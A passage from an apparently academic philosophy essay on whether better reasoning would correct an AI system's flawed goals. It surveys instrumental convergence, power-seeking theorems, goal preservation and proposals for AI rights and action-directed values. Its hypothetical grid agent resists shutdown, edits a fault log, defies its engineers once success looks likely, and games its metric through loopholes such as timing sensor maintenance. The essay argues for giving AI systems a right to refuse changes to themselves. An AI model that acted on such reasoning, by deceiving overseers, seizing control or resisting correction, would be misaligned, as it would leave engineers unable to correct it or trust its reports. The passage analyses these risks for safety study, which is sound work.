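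Dung answers that responsiveness to ethics may still be only an ability. This dismisses Railton's view too quickly if Railton means a responsiveness that includes being moved to act, but Railton would then need evidence that the motivation comes with the skill. According to Dung, such evidence would have to show that some abilities are impossible to have or learn without particular final goals.

So far, reinforcement learning suggests that better reasoning would not correct bad goals. Dung points out that developers can train a system to excel at almost any reward function, as long as the rewards aren't too rare. He assumes that the reward function determines the system's final goal. The key-collecting agent shows that this is too simple, because it learned to pursue something it was never rewarded for. But that agent doesn't support Railton's view either. Dung leaves open whether developers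 could use an arbitrary reward function to train a system that is competent at a wide range of real tasks.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that knowledge and values can't be separated, at least in language models. Any agent in the real world faces more possible actions than it could ever examine. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, an agent would have to consider hurricanes, rust, nesting birds and software bugs, then all the ways of dealing with each, then how those remedies interfere with one another, which is more than any computer could do. Living things cope because evolution gave them many partial values, such as a dislike of bitter tastes, that rule out most options before any thinking starts. Heylighen thinks language models acquire a similar filter from human writing, in which people rarely present murder as a solution. If a model were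 asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, he says, it would search for materials and machinery, and he puts the probability that it would propose human flesh at zero.

This plausibly explains why chatbots usually give decent answers, but it is less convincing as a reason to think that a capable system can't have a bad goal. An embezzler also needs a sense of what is relevant, which he uses to work out which accounts nobody checks. A model could learn from the many embezzlers, real and fictional, in human writing. An agent also doesn't have to examine every possible plan, since it can settle for the first one that looks likely to work.

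Dung notes that commercial language models also go through reinforcement learning after learning from text. Heylighen himself warns that the harder developers push a system to maximise one measure, the more it will exploit loopholes. He expects such pressure to make the system less flexible and so less intelligent, even at its own task. That may be true in an extreme case, but the grid agent could lose a little flexibility and still be quite capable of editing a log.

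### Whether a rule about means needs reasons for ends

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard attacks the idea of purely instrumental reason more directly. Fehige defines this view in *Instrumentalism* as the doctrine that people can choose means more or less rationally, but that their ends can't be rational or irrational in themselves. In *The normativity of instrumental reason*, first published in 1997, Korsgaard argues that the view is incoherent because nothing requires us to take the means to our ends unless some principles direct us to adopt certain ends.

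If a smoker decides to quit and then buys cigarettes, we can say he has failed to take the means to his end only if we suppose he is committed to quitting in some way that persists through the craving. If his end is simply whatever he wants most at the moment, the purchase may only show that he now wants a cigarette more. Korsgaard thinks a mere desire can't commit him to quitting in that way. The rule "take the means to your ends" applies to people whatever they happen to want, so its authority can't come from any particular desire. Anyone who accepts it has already accepted one demand of pure reason, and so has weaker grounds for dismissing others, such as Kant's moral law.

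Korsgaard argues, in Wallace's (2001) summary, that anyone who chooses an action accepts a general principle about which features of their situation give them reasons. Accepting such a principle commits them to the moral law as well as to taking the necessary means. Wallace calls this approach "extremely ambitious". If the argument succeeds, a clever villain is inconsistent, because he relies on the authority of reason when he plans but ignores it when he chooses his victims.

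The inconsistency might not change how an AI system behaves. Korsgaard asks why someone *ought* to take the means to an end, whereas Bostrom's definition concerns only how well a system does so. A chess program can look for strong moves without anyone showing that it ought to. Bostrom warns that questions about what counts as fully rational shouldn't distract us from very powerful systems that fall short of that standard. Even if Korsgaard's argument is sound and the paperclip maker is not a rational agent in her sense, it could still make just as many paperclips.

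The argument is more useful as advice to developers. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, believe that no purely instrumental agent will solve the problems of alignment and control, and that machines should reason about what their ends ought to be. They welcome the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal for agents that stay uncertain about what people want, but people sometimes want bad things, and an agent that only served their wishes would serve those too. They also find the uncertainty in Russell's design rather arbitrary. They argue that an agent that responded to good reasons for having an end would have a principled ground for doubt, because it could ask whether the end was any good.

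Wright and Sparks add that a machine with sophisticated means to pointless ends "isn't really an intelligent machine". Refusing to call it intelligent wouldn't make it less dangerous, but the proposal behind the remark is worth taking seriously. An agent that cared about good reasons might correct its other goals. However, caring about good reasons is itself a very good goal, and developers would have to build it in. They would need a training score that captures good reasons, which is the problem of outer alignment again. They would also need the agent to acquire a real disposition to follow those reasons and not just a habit of sounding thoughtful, which is the problem of inner alignment.

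### The timing problem

Dung's paperclip maker has no motive to revise its goal because it judges the revision by the goal it already has. Bostrom calls the general version of this argument goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. He allows exceptions. An agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they will trade with it. It might discard part of a goal if storing that part takes more resources than its likely effect justifies. Or it might already want to become a different kind of agent, such as a compassionate one.

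Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that even in ordinary cases, rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for reasons). People who predict that AI systems will guard their goals rely on means-rationality alone.

Suppose the grid agent wants the number in the fault log to stay low all week. On Monday it learns that an update that night will erase this goal unless it ticks a box, and it leaves the box unticked. On Tuesday it does nothing to keep the number low, but it no longer has that goal, so it isn't neglecting the means to anything it wants. Southan and colleagues conclude that dropping a goal is not a failure to take the means to a goal one has, because the agent never has a goal and fails at it at the same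 time.

A natural objection is that the agent went wrong on Monday, because it wanted a low number all week and didn't tick the box, which was a necessary means. Southan and colleagues agree that an agent normally shouldn't deprive itself of means it will need later. They make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because by the time the agent fails to achieve the goal, it is no longer trying to achieve it. That exception is hard to accept. Someone who wants to catch an early train but doesn't set an alarm has neglected the means that night, whatever she wants in the morning.

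Looking for a single moment of irrationality may also be a mistake. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that a person can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment within it. A plausible example is a writer who puts off her book for one more day, every day for ten years. If Tenenbaum is right, Southan and colleagues could show that the grid agent made no mistake on Monday or on Tuesday without showing that it was rational over the week.

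Part of the disagreement is about what it means to have a goal. Let *s*ₜ be the state of the world at time *t*, and let *V*ₜ be the way the agent scores states at that time, so that *V*₀ is its present goal. One agent might choose the plan with the highest expected total of *V*₀(*s*ₜ) over all future times. It judges the whole future by its present goal, so it ticks the box. Another agent might maximise the total of *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ), judging each moment by whatever goal it will have by then. That agent is not attached to its present goal, but it has an incentive to acquire one that is very easy to satisfy, such as wanting the log to contain a number. Neither formula favours goals that are good for the people who depend on the grid.

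Southan and colleagues are arguing about what rationality requires, which doesn't determine which of these agents developers will build. If they are right, an agent may drop a good goal as well as a bad one without being irrational. It would still need ends-rationality or some other value to choose what to pursue instead. The practical benefit is more limited. An agent with no rational need to guard its goals may be less inclined to resist engineers who want to change them. In that case the engineers, rather than the agent's reasoning, would correct the goal.

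### If an AI found the true morality

Moral realists can hope that better reasoning would lead an AI towards true values. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares morality with mathematics. If moral truths are real in the way theorems are, she argues, people, AI systems and extraterrestrials should all be able to discover the same ones. She thinks there is a decent chance of this, but no certainty, because nobody knows exactly what the true values are or how a mind finds them. She adds that recognising an obligation doesn't force anyone to fulfil it, since a free agent can break a moral law, unlike a physical one.

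Sekatskaya describes a second route that doesn't need objective truths. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes because they face similar conditions. Social beings may likewise arrive at similar norms, such as a rule against killing members of their own group, because groups without such norms fall apart. This works only while the agents need one another. A very powerful AI system might not need people, and unlike people it could rewrite itself, so Sekatskaya asks why it wouldn't delete its moral sense.

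Her answer is a thought experiment about a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop people caring about babies. Most people would refuse it, even for a reward and with no risk of punishment, because they care about babies now. An AI system that truly identified with humane values might refuse its own version of the pill for the same reason, but a paperclip maker could likewise refuse a pill that would give it a conscience. The thought experiment therefore gives some reason to expect that a system would keep good values once it had them, but no reason to expect that a system with bad values would acquire good ones.

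Suppose the grid agent did find the true morality and adopt it. Sekatskaya accepts that it would then be obliged to disobey any instruction that conflicted with that morality. During a cold spell, it might refuse to restart a coal plant that the engineers wanted running, because of the harm the smoke would do. It might be right to refuse, but the engineers would have no easy way to tell whether it had discovered a moral truth or was confidently mistaken.

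A moral agent might not be safe either. Müller and Cannon note that there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, though they don't advocate it. Dung observes that if extinction were morally good, we probably shouldn't resist it. Most people would take the conclusion that extinction is good as proof that the reasoning had gone wrong. But anyone who relies on an AI to discover what morality requires can't also guarantee in advance that acting on its discoveries will leave people unharmed.

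Sekatskaya thinks an AI system will hold humane values sincerely only if it is free to develop its own character and has a legal right to refuse changes that others want to make to it. These conditions would make a mistake harder to repair, because an agent that had settled on the wrong values would have the same right, and its engineers could no longer retrain it without its consent.

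## Whether flawed goals make harmful actions rational

If reasoning doesn't correct an agent's bad goal, the agent might still behave well if doing harm would serve that goal poorly. Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the best-known reason to doubt this. They argue that agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek survival and resources, even at people's expense. If they are right, better reasoning about means makes an agent with a flawed goal more dangerous. Their critics reply that seeking power has drawbacks, and that an agent that reasons well would take them into account.

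### The argument from instrumental convergence

In 2008 Omohundro predicted that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone counteracts them. Bostrom prefers to talk about reasons, because "drive" suggests an urge that willpower could resist. A machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi has a reason to stay on even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't calculate anything once someone turns it off. It also has reason to improve its own thinking and acquire more computers.

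The argument that such agents are dangerous runs roughly as follows:

1. A very capable agent could have a flawed final goal, as the orthogonality thesis implies.
2. For most final goals, an agent is more likely to succeed if it survives and gains resources and power.
3. An agent that reasons well about means will therefore pursue these things.
4. It will pursue them even where this does people great harm, because people could interfere with it and use resources that it wants.
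5. So a very capable agent with a flawed goal is likely to do great harm, even if the goal sounds harmless.

Bostrom himself allows that an agent may gain little from seeking resources if it has no easy way to get and use them, or if rivals of similar power already hold them.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad argues that people often conflate three increasingly strong claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that their success would permanently end humanity's control of its future. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but most of the evidence supports only the first.

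In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow explains why showing that something would be useful to an agent doesn't show that the agent will pursue it. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he would probably fail. Whether it makes sense to pursue something depends on the downsides, the chance of success and the alternatives. Some people reply that the downsides would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow points out that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires, which the argument was supposed to leave open.

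Thorstad also says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because his other values would stop him. An agent can therefore find money useful without taking every opportunity to get it. But the example doesn't show that an agent with flawed goals would have those values. A robber with no concern for fairness or other people would have only practical reasons not to rob the bank, and Thorstad has removed the main one, the risk of prison.

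His cancer example has a similar limit. GPT-4o's refusal showed that a crude instruction needn't become a model's only goal. But the model was answering a question in a conversation and had no opportunity to act, so its answer is little evidence of how a system would behave if training had given it a crude goal.

Thorstad is more persuasive about the degree of misalignment. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would expect it to overthrow a government. The strongest claim requires showing that an agent cares far too little about whether it disempowers people, or cares so much about something else that it outweighs this concern. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nations, which may seek power without trying to destroy every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about the welfare of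 people elsewhere.

Thorstad's bar of disempowering humanity is high, though. The grid agent could do serious harm just by hiding a failing transformer that supplies a hospital, which requires very little power and no desire to rule anyone.

### Counting possible goals

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the argument on a mathematical footing in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They measure an agent's power in a situation by how well it could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. In Thorstad's presentation, the power of a state *s* is

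Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\* is the total reward the agent gets by acting perfectly from *s* onwards, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the formula subtracts because power concerns the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The theorems show that, in a precise sense, most reward functions favour keeping options open.

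Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle in one of two rooms. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and staying on is better in the other four. With ninety-nine rooms, shutdown would get the highest reward in only one of every hundred assignments.

Thorstad responds by adding Dreamland, a place that the agent can enter but never leave and that contains a huge number of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The same counting method now implies that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland, so engineers could make agents safe by telling them about it. If a sensible agent would see these states as much the same, then counting states was not a good guide to its behaviour in the original argument either.

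Thorstad also objects that the theorems count goals an agent might have had, which may be nothing like the goals it was likely to get. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he puts on those two outcomes would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he was ever close to becoming one. Training likewise doesn't pick an AI's goals at random.

That seems right, and it limits what we can predict about trained systems from the theorems. But if we know an agent's goal, we don't need to count other goals. The grid agent can keep the number in the log low only while it is running, so it has some reason to avoid shutdown. How strong that reason is depends on its other goals and how the engineers could respond.

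### How strong the tendency is

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Even then, he finds only three tendencies: to leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to prefer choices that leave it more choices later. The tendency to keep its desires is open to the timing problem. He finds no general tendency to seek resources or survival. For example, an agent whose only goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible would do worse if it stopped to take over the dairy industry.

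Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds somewhat more truth in the original argument. He treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers everything a second does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first also lets the agent improve on every option in the second, whatever the agent wants, the agent is almost certain to choose it. The agent may even accept some risk to reach that position.

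But real choices usually open some options and close others, and then it may be impossible to say which position is more powerful. Tarsney's proof uses a case with four possible outcomes. One button lets an agent rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving an equal chance of each of the other three. A second button lets it raise the probability of one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the others. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest will press the first button. An agent that wants just one outcome will press the second, because a half is better than a third. We can't predict an agent's choice from a desire for power without knowing which kind of agent it is.

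The exception is absolute power, which would let an agent bring about any outcome with certainty. Near-absolute power would tempt most agents of the kind Tarsney describes, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a lot to get it. In a world with many powerful agents, where nobody can get close to absolute power and trying to is risky, this tendency may be of little use for predicting what agents will do. Tarsney leaves open what an agent would do if it had only a limited chance of success and a lot to lose.

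Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that a reason to do something is always a reason to do it rather than something else. Almost any agent has a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none, but this is alarming only if those are its only options. It would also be alarming if almost any agent had a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones, but Sharadin denies this. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

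Bostrom has a partial answer. He imagines an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking that there are 32, and acquire more equipment to check again, because each test makes it slightly more certain. The benefit soon becomes tiny, but an agent that simply maximises its chance of success will keep going as long as the extra checks don't use up anything it cares about. So Sharadin's gum buyer isn't safe just because his goal is modest; he must also be satisfied with "probably enough" or mind the effort of making more certain.

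Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, thinks designers should stop treating every instrumental goal as a defect. He borrows Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which is what must be true for some end to be achieved. Bricks are not by nature part of a house, but anyone who wants a certain kind of house needs them. Similarly, if developers give a system a long-term end in a world of scarce resources, it may need to acquire some of those resources. Other instrumental goals may arise by accident, when training, a user's request and the system's surroundings combine unexpectedly. Fourie compares this to a man who goes to the market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money.

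He concludes that developers can't remove all such goals as they would a software bug, and should instead manage them through a system's ends, its surroundings and the actions open to it. For instance, they could shorten the period over which it plans. "Necessity" may be too strong a word, since there is usually more than one way to achieve an end, and seizing power is rarely the only one. But the practical advice is sensible. The grid agent needs electricity, passwords and control of some breakers to do its job, so its engineers want it to take some interest in resources but not to seek more than they gave it.

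### When seeking power would pay

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out what would have to be true before an AI system went rogue, by which he means seeking power in ways its developers didn't intend. Some conditions concern agency, such as that the system must make plans, act on them consistently, and consider a plan that involves going rogue. Other conditions concern motivation, such as that the system must care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. For example, a coding agent with ten minutes to finish a task might find extra computers useful but have no time to steal them.

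Carlsmith thinks companies are likely to build agents that meet these conditions, or come close, because good assistants and employees would meet them. He is much less sure about the remaining condition, that going rogue must be the better choice overall. Whether it is depends on the chance of success and on four attitudes, which he illustrates with an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal ten million dollars. She thinks she has about an even chance of getting away with it. Her choice also depends on how much she likes her present job and salary, how much she wants ten million dollars if she has to spend it as a fugitive, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

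Of these factors, an instrumental reason to seek power directly affects only how much the agent wants what it would gain. Developers could try to influence the others. Carlsmith distinguishes motivation control, which shapes what an agent wants, from option control, which shapes what it can do. Societies use both to prevent crime, by teaching children that theft is wrong and by putting locks on doors. Carlsmith thinks researchers have paid too much attention to the extremes, where an agent is safe either no matter what it can do or no matter what it wants.

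His framework also explains why older arguments for catastrophe seemed so strong. They usually imagined an AI system that could take over the world easily and in many different ways. Such a system doesn't need to worry about failure, and if it objects to one method, it can probably find another that it accepts. Its choice then depends only on whether it would prefer a world under its control to the best alternative, and even a weak instrumental reason could be enough to make it prefer control.

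### A worked example

Suppose the grid agent can either leave the fault log to the engineers or try to take control of it. Leaving it alone is worth 40 to the agent, because the engineers keep it running and the number stays fairly low. Taking control successfully is worth 100. If it tries and fails, the engineers replace it, which is worth 0. If the chance of success is *p*, trying is worth 100*p* on average, so the agent tries to take control when *p* is greater than 0.4.

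At first the agent is a mediocre planner with a 0.2 chance of success. Defiance is worth 20, less than compliance, so it complies. Then an upgrade improves its planning and raises its chance to 0.6. Defiance is now worth 60, so it tries to take control. Its goal hasn't changed, and the engineers have done nothing different. Anyone who had judged the agent by its record of compliance would have been misled. Bostrom also warns that if an agent cooperates only because cooperation serves its goal, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn" once its situation changed.

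Better reasoning can also lead an agent to comply. An overconfident agent might recklessly try to evade its engineers because it believes its chance of success is 0.5 when it is really 0.2. A better forecaster would see the mistake and comply. This is the strongest case for prudence, but it depends on the agent having overestimated its chance. Once the estimate is accurate, any further skill at evading the engineers raises the real chance of success.

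Let *C* be the value of compliance, *S* the value of successful defiance and *F* the value of failure. The agent defies when *pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* is greater than *C*. As long as success is worth more than failure, this means that it defies when *p* is greater than (*C* − *F*)/(*S* − *F*). The engineers can raise this threshold in several ways:

| Change | Example | Chance above which the agent defies |
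|---|---|---|
| None | Compliance 40, success 100, failure 0 | 0.40 |
| Better offer | Compliance rises to 70 | 0.70 |
| Harsher penalty | Failure falls to −100 | 0.70 |
| More modest goal | Success falls to 50 | 0.80 |
| Dislike of risk | Agent goes by the square root of each value | 0.63 |

Each of these changes makes the agent comply when its chance of success is 0.6. Stronger checks instead leave the threshold at 0.4 and reduce the chance of success, say from 0.6 to 0.3, perhaps because a second program keeps its own copy of the log.

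None of the changes in the table would be enough if the agent's chance rose to 0.95. The penalty for failure hardly matters to an agent that almost never fails, and neither does a dislike of risk. To make it comply even when success is certain, compliance must be worth at least as much to it as success. The engineers could offer it 100 for complying, or give it a goal so modest that control of the log is worth no more than 40. (An agent that minded deceiving the engineers for its own sake would lose something even when it succeeded, but that is a value about how to act and not prudence.)

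The changes can also have side effects. Sekatskaya imagines waking up as an AI whose designers tell it to adopt their values or be destroyed. She says she would first react with mistrust and wouldn't wholeheartedly accept the values. A purely prudent agent would also notice that the penalty depends on what the designers suspect, so it would have a reason to influence those suspicions. A dislike of risk could backfire too, because if the engineers might replace the agent at any time, leaving them in charge could look like the riskier choice.

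### Making cooperation worthwhile

The philosopher David Gauthier offered a more ambitious defence of prudence in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that self-interested people have reason to become the kind of people who keep their agreements, at least with others who are likely to do the same. Other people can often recognise someone who cheats whenever he would gain from it, and they leave him out of their deals.

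Suppose, as in the grid example, that an honest deal is worth 40, cheating a trusting partner is worth 100, and having no deal is worth 0. If partners always trust honest people, being a cheat is worth more than being honest only when partners fail to spot a cheat more than 40 per cent of the time. Because nobody in this argument starts with good values, the argument comes closer than most to deriving safe conduct from reasoning about means alone.

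The argument that a purely instrumental reasoner would keep its deals faces a well-known difficulty. Once a partner has delivered its side, cheating may be the better choice, and it isn't obvious why such a reasoner would hold back. Gauthier thought that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it, but many philosophers disagree. Bostrom suggests that an agent could make promise-keeping a final goal. This avoids the problem, but only by changing the agent's goals, and others would still need a way to verify the change. The argument also depends on deception being difficult, which may not be true for an agent much cleverer than its partners.

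Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, apply similar reasoning to law. They argue that current law gives AI systems that are at least as capable as people little reason to cooperate. An AI system is its company's property. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, the company will want to replace it with one with an 80 per cent overlap. The system can foresee this and has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, but both would be better off at peace.

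Threatening the system with punishment does little good, because it already expects people to turn it off. In the grid example, expecting shutdown would lower the value of compliance from 40 to perhaps 5, so the agent would risk defiance at any chance of success above 0.05. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would solve the problem. People couldn't credibly promise to respect that right as AI systems grew more powerful, and whatever the systems gained from it, people would lose.

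They propose instead that AI systems should have rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations do. A treaty against mutual destruction would be worthless, since nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. But courts could enforce small bargains. People might give an AI system computing power to use for its own goals in return for a cure for a disease. Each exchange would leave both sides better off, and a war would end all future exchanges. If trade were worth 4 a year to the grid agent, ten years of it would be worth 40 and twenty years 80. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) explores related contracts that language-model agents negotiate with one another, on the grounds that agents unable to commit themselves may have an incentive to deceive.

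This can raise the value of compliance, but it is hard to combine with Fourie's advice to shorten planning horizons. An agent that cares only about the next hour has little use for power, but it also loses little if trade ends. If it can gain something within the hour by editing the log, the prospect of twenty good years won't stop it. Longer horizons make bargaining possible, but they also give an agent time to benefit from taking control.

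Trade also requires people to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein argue that people may have it for longer than many expect, even if AI systems become better at every valuable task. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still gains by leaving the typing to him, because her time is worth more in court. An AI system might hire people for the same reason. But this shows only that trading with people is better for the system than having no dealings with them. A very powerful system could instead take the land and power stations that people use, which might be worth more to it than anything people would do for pay. Giving AI systems property rights could make this easier, since a system that has grown rich through honest trade may have a better chance of defying people successfully.

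Salib and Goldstein accept that catastrophic conflict could still occur even with such rights. Gauthier accepted a harsher limit, that a morality based on mutual advantage doesn't protect those who have nothing to offer. People could eventually have nothing to offer a much more capable agent, and if it had cooperated only for its own advantage, it would then have no reason to continue.

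## Whether values about how to act can make up for flawed goals

Several writers hope that action-directed values could keep an AI system safe even if its goals are flawed. These values concern what an agent does and how, not only the outcome. For example, an agent that values honesty, unlike a merely prudent one, has a reason to be honest even when it is sure to get away with lying.

Such a value could change the grid agent's choice in the earlier example, where leaving the fault log alone was worth 40, taking control of it 100 and a failed attempt 0. Suppose the agent also hates falsifying records, which taking control would involve, and subtracts 70 for doing it whether or not anyone finds out. Even if success is certain, taking control is now worth only 30, which is less than 40, so the agent leaves the log alone.

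### Motives to reject harmful options

Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) makes a detailed case for relying on such values. It replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that training will leave AI systems with a complicated mix of strange drives that happened to earn high scores. They think a superintelligent system would then take over the world and reshape it to suit those drives, leaving almost nothing that people would value.

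Carlsmith finds the strange drives plausible. He also grants that if a very powerful system pursued a slightly wrong long-term goal as hard as it could, the result would be roughly worthless to people. But he thinks this matters mainly for an AI that people would trust to run the world without correction, and he doesn't want anyone to build one. He notes that such a system would have reason to take over even if its goals were perfect, since it could then do more good. He would rather have systems that follow instructions and refuse any chance to seize power.

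The most important part of such a system is its motive to reject certain actions, which is different from wanting fewer of those actions to happen. An agent that wanted to minimise its own lying would tell one lie today to avoid telling five next week, but an agent that refuses to lie would stay honest today even if the five lies followed, because it considers only whether what it is about to say is a lie. Carlsmith wants systems to treat instructions in the same way. Such a system would obey an order to shut down even though it could follow no instructions afterwards, so it would have no reason to seize power to protect its own future obedience.

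Carlsmith argues that a motive to reject bad actions can be slightly wrong and still work. He thinks rejecting bad actions is more like sorting photographs of cats, while pursuing a long-term goal is more like trying to produce the most cat-like image possible. Someone with a slightly odd idea of a cat will still sort nearly all the photographs correctly. But errors in that idea matter much more in a search for the most cat-like image, which may end with something no one else would call a cat.

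Carlsmith also imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The difference leads to catastrophe only if it shows up in a dangerous situation the AI actually meets and makes the AI seek power instead of just behaving oddly. Two honest people may disagree about far-fetched examples, yet we could reasonably trust both in an unusual case. Carlsmith says nobody has given a good argument that small errors in such motives would usually be disastrous.

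But a value about means is learned in training and can misgeneralise just as goals can. The grid agent might learn never to make a false entry, or it might learn never to make one that an engineer could check. If engineers could check every entry during training, the two lessons would produce identical behaviour there. In an earlier essay, Carlsmith calls the general problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can't find out whether a system would refuse a real chance to take over without giving it one, so they have to infer the answer from tests in which it can do little damage.

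People make similar inferences about each other. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him, although the friend has never had a good opportunity. He thinks developers could eventually have even better evidence about AI systems, because they can test a system in a huge number of situations and see how each change in training affects it. But they can't yet read a system's motives directly, and they may reward a lie they fail to notice during training. He adds that a system that learned to lie or cheat this way wouldn't necessarily want to take over the world. This is somewhat reassuring about human extinction but less so about the grid, where one well-hidden fault could cut off power to a hospital.

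### Loopholes and weights

A capable planner may also find a harmful act that its scruples don't cover. Suppose the grid agent won't write a false record, but it can schedule maintenance on the fault sensors whenever a storm is due. The log then shows fewer faults, though every entry is true. The penalty of 70 no longer applies, so the agent tries this plan whenever its chance of success is above 0.4, as it would with no scruples. If the engineers forbid the plan, the agent can look for another.

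AI researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, and Carlsmith counts it among the most serious for his proposal. It would affect even a system with the best human scruples if it had enough different ways to take power. It also weakens his comparison with sorting photographs, because an agent with a strong goal is in effect searching for the photographs where its own idea of a cat is wrong. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that errors in a value matter more when the value has to restrain a separate drive towards some outcome.

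He would prefer a system with no such separate drive, which would pursue an outcome only because it was instructed to. If it stopped following its instructions, it might also stop pursuing the outcome. It would then be less useful, but that is much easier to deal with than a system that seizes power. This is a good answer for an agent that takes its goals from instructions. But the grid agent already wants a low number for its own sake, so its scruples have to restrain a separate drive.

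Even without a loophole, the agent's aversion has to be strong enough. If control of the log were worth 1,000 to the agent instead of 100, an aversion of 70 would stop it only when its chance of success was below 0.11. Developers could try to make the ban absolute, but Carlsmith warns that an agent with an absolute ban may become obsessed with the slightest risk of breaking it. A grid agent that must never make a false entry might refuse to log any fault at all, because every sensor is occasionally wrong. He therefore favours a strong but limited aversion, and admits that the right strength may be hard to find. The aversion also has to cover what the agent creates, because an agent that won't lie could still write a program that lies for it.

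One reader who replied to the essay doubts that current training would instil such values deeply. On this view, people sometimes keep to rules because they care about what kind of person they are, whereas developers mostly train AI systems to achieve results. A system would then plan for the result and treat the rule as an outside constraint to get around. Carlsmith points out that today's chatbots behave fairly well in situations their training didn't cover. This is some evidence, but few of those situations gave a chatbot a real chance to take power.

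Carlsmith would rather not depend on his proposal for long. He is more hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, whose options developers can still restrict. He wants to use these systems to find safer methods. Relying on the good conduct of smarter-than-human systems with strange drives seems to him "extremely dangerous".

### Doing mathematics mathematically

The grid agent's honesty conflicts with its goal. The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* (2026) proposes agents that would avoid this conflict by having no goal separate from their way of acting. Its slogan is "promote x x-ingly". An earlier essay, *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, gives similar examples, such as promoting science scientifically and promoting peace peacefully.

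The proposal takes its name from *eudaimonia*, the Greek word for a flourishing life. A eudaimonic practice consists of actions, habits, resources and standards for judging actions. It is eudaimonic because actions that score well by those standards tend to lead to more actions that score well. Eudaimonic rationality is the reasoning of someone who takes part in such a practice. They try to raise the total score of its actions, but only through actions that score well themselves.

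Mathematics is the main example. The mathematician Terence Tao has observed that the best mathematics builds on earlier work and leads to further discoveries. An elegant proof might suggest a new definition, which someone else uses to prove a stronger theorem. So a mathematician who wants the subject to thrive can do little better, as a mathematician, than to produce excellent mathematics. The essay calls this the material efficacy condition, meaning that the best mathematical actions are also roughly the ones that do most for mathematics in future.

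Doing good mathematics is only roughly the same as helping mathematics. Suppose a billionaire promises 100 billion dollars for mathematical research if a leading mathematician does some long division by hand. The long division would be poor mathematics, but it would help mathematics more than a brilliant proof.

The restriction to mathematical actions is the important part for safety. An AI mathematician of this kind would try to influence the future of mathematics only by contributing good work. Similarly, scientists who promote science scientifically publish their results and let others judge them. One person's mistaken certainty then does less harm than it would if scientists wanted the truth to spread by any means, since they might then use fraud, bribery or slander whenever they felt sure they were right.

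The difficulty is deciding what counts as doing mathematics. It presumably includes picking up a pen, and perhaps taking the bus to the office. For an AI system it might include searching for papers or running a program. The Gradient essay discusses whether it would also include stripping the Earth for computing power, and offers no simple rule that excludes this. It suggests leaving the search for resources to a separate "support practice" with its own standards, much as a couples' therapist helps a marriage without being part of it. But an AI therapist on Mars might then take good care of one couple and strip the Earth for resources to help them better.

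The essay relies on virtues that apply to everything an agent does, such as kindness and honesty, to stop the therapist. So the practice's own standards don't make the agent safe, and a good mathematician or therapist also needs to be kind.

The essay describes in words how an agent would weigh a virtue, and the rule can be written as a formula. For honesty, the value of an action *a* is

*U*(*a*) = *f*(honesty of *a*) + *g*(expected honesty of the agent's later actions, given *a*).

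Both *f* and *g* have upper limits, and the limit on *g* is lower. Suppose *f* runs from 0 to 10 and *g* from 0 to 3. The agent has made an error and can respond in three ways:

| Action | Honesty now | Future honesty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the error bluntly | 9 | 1 | 10 |
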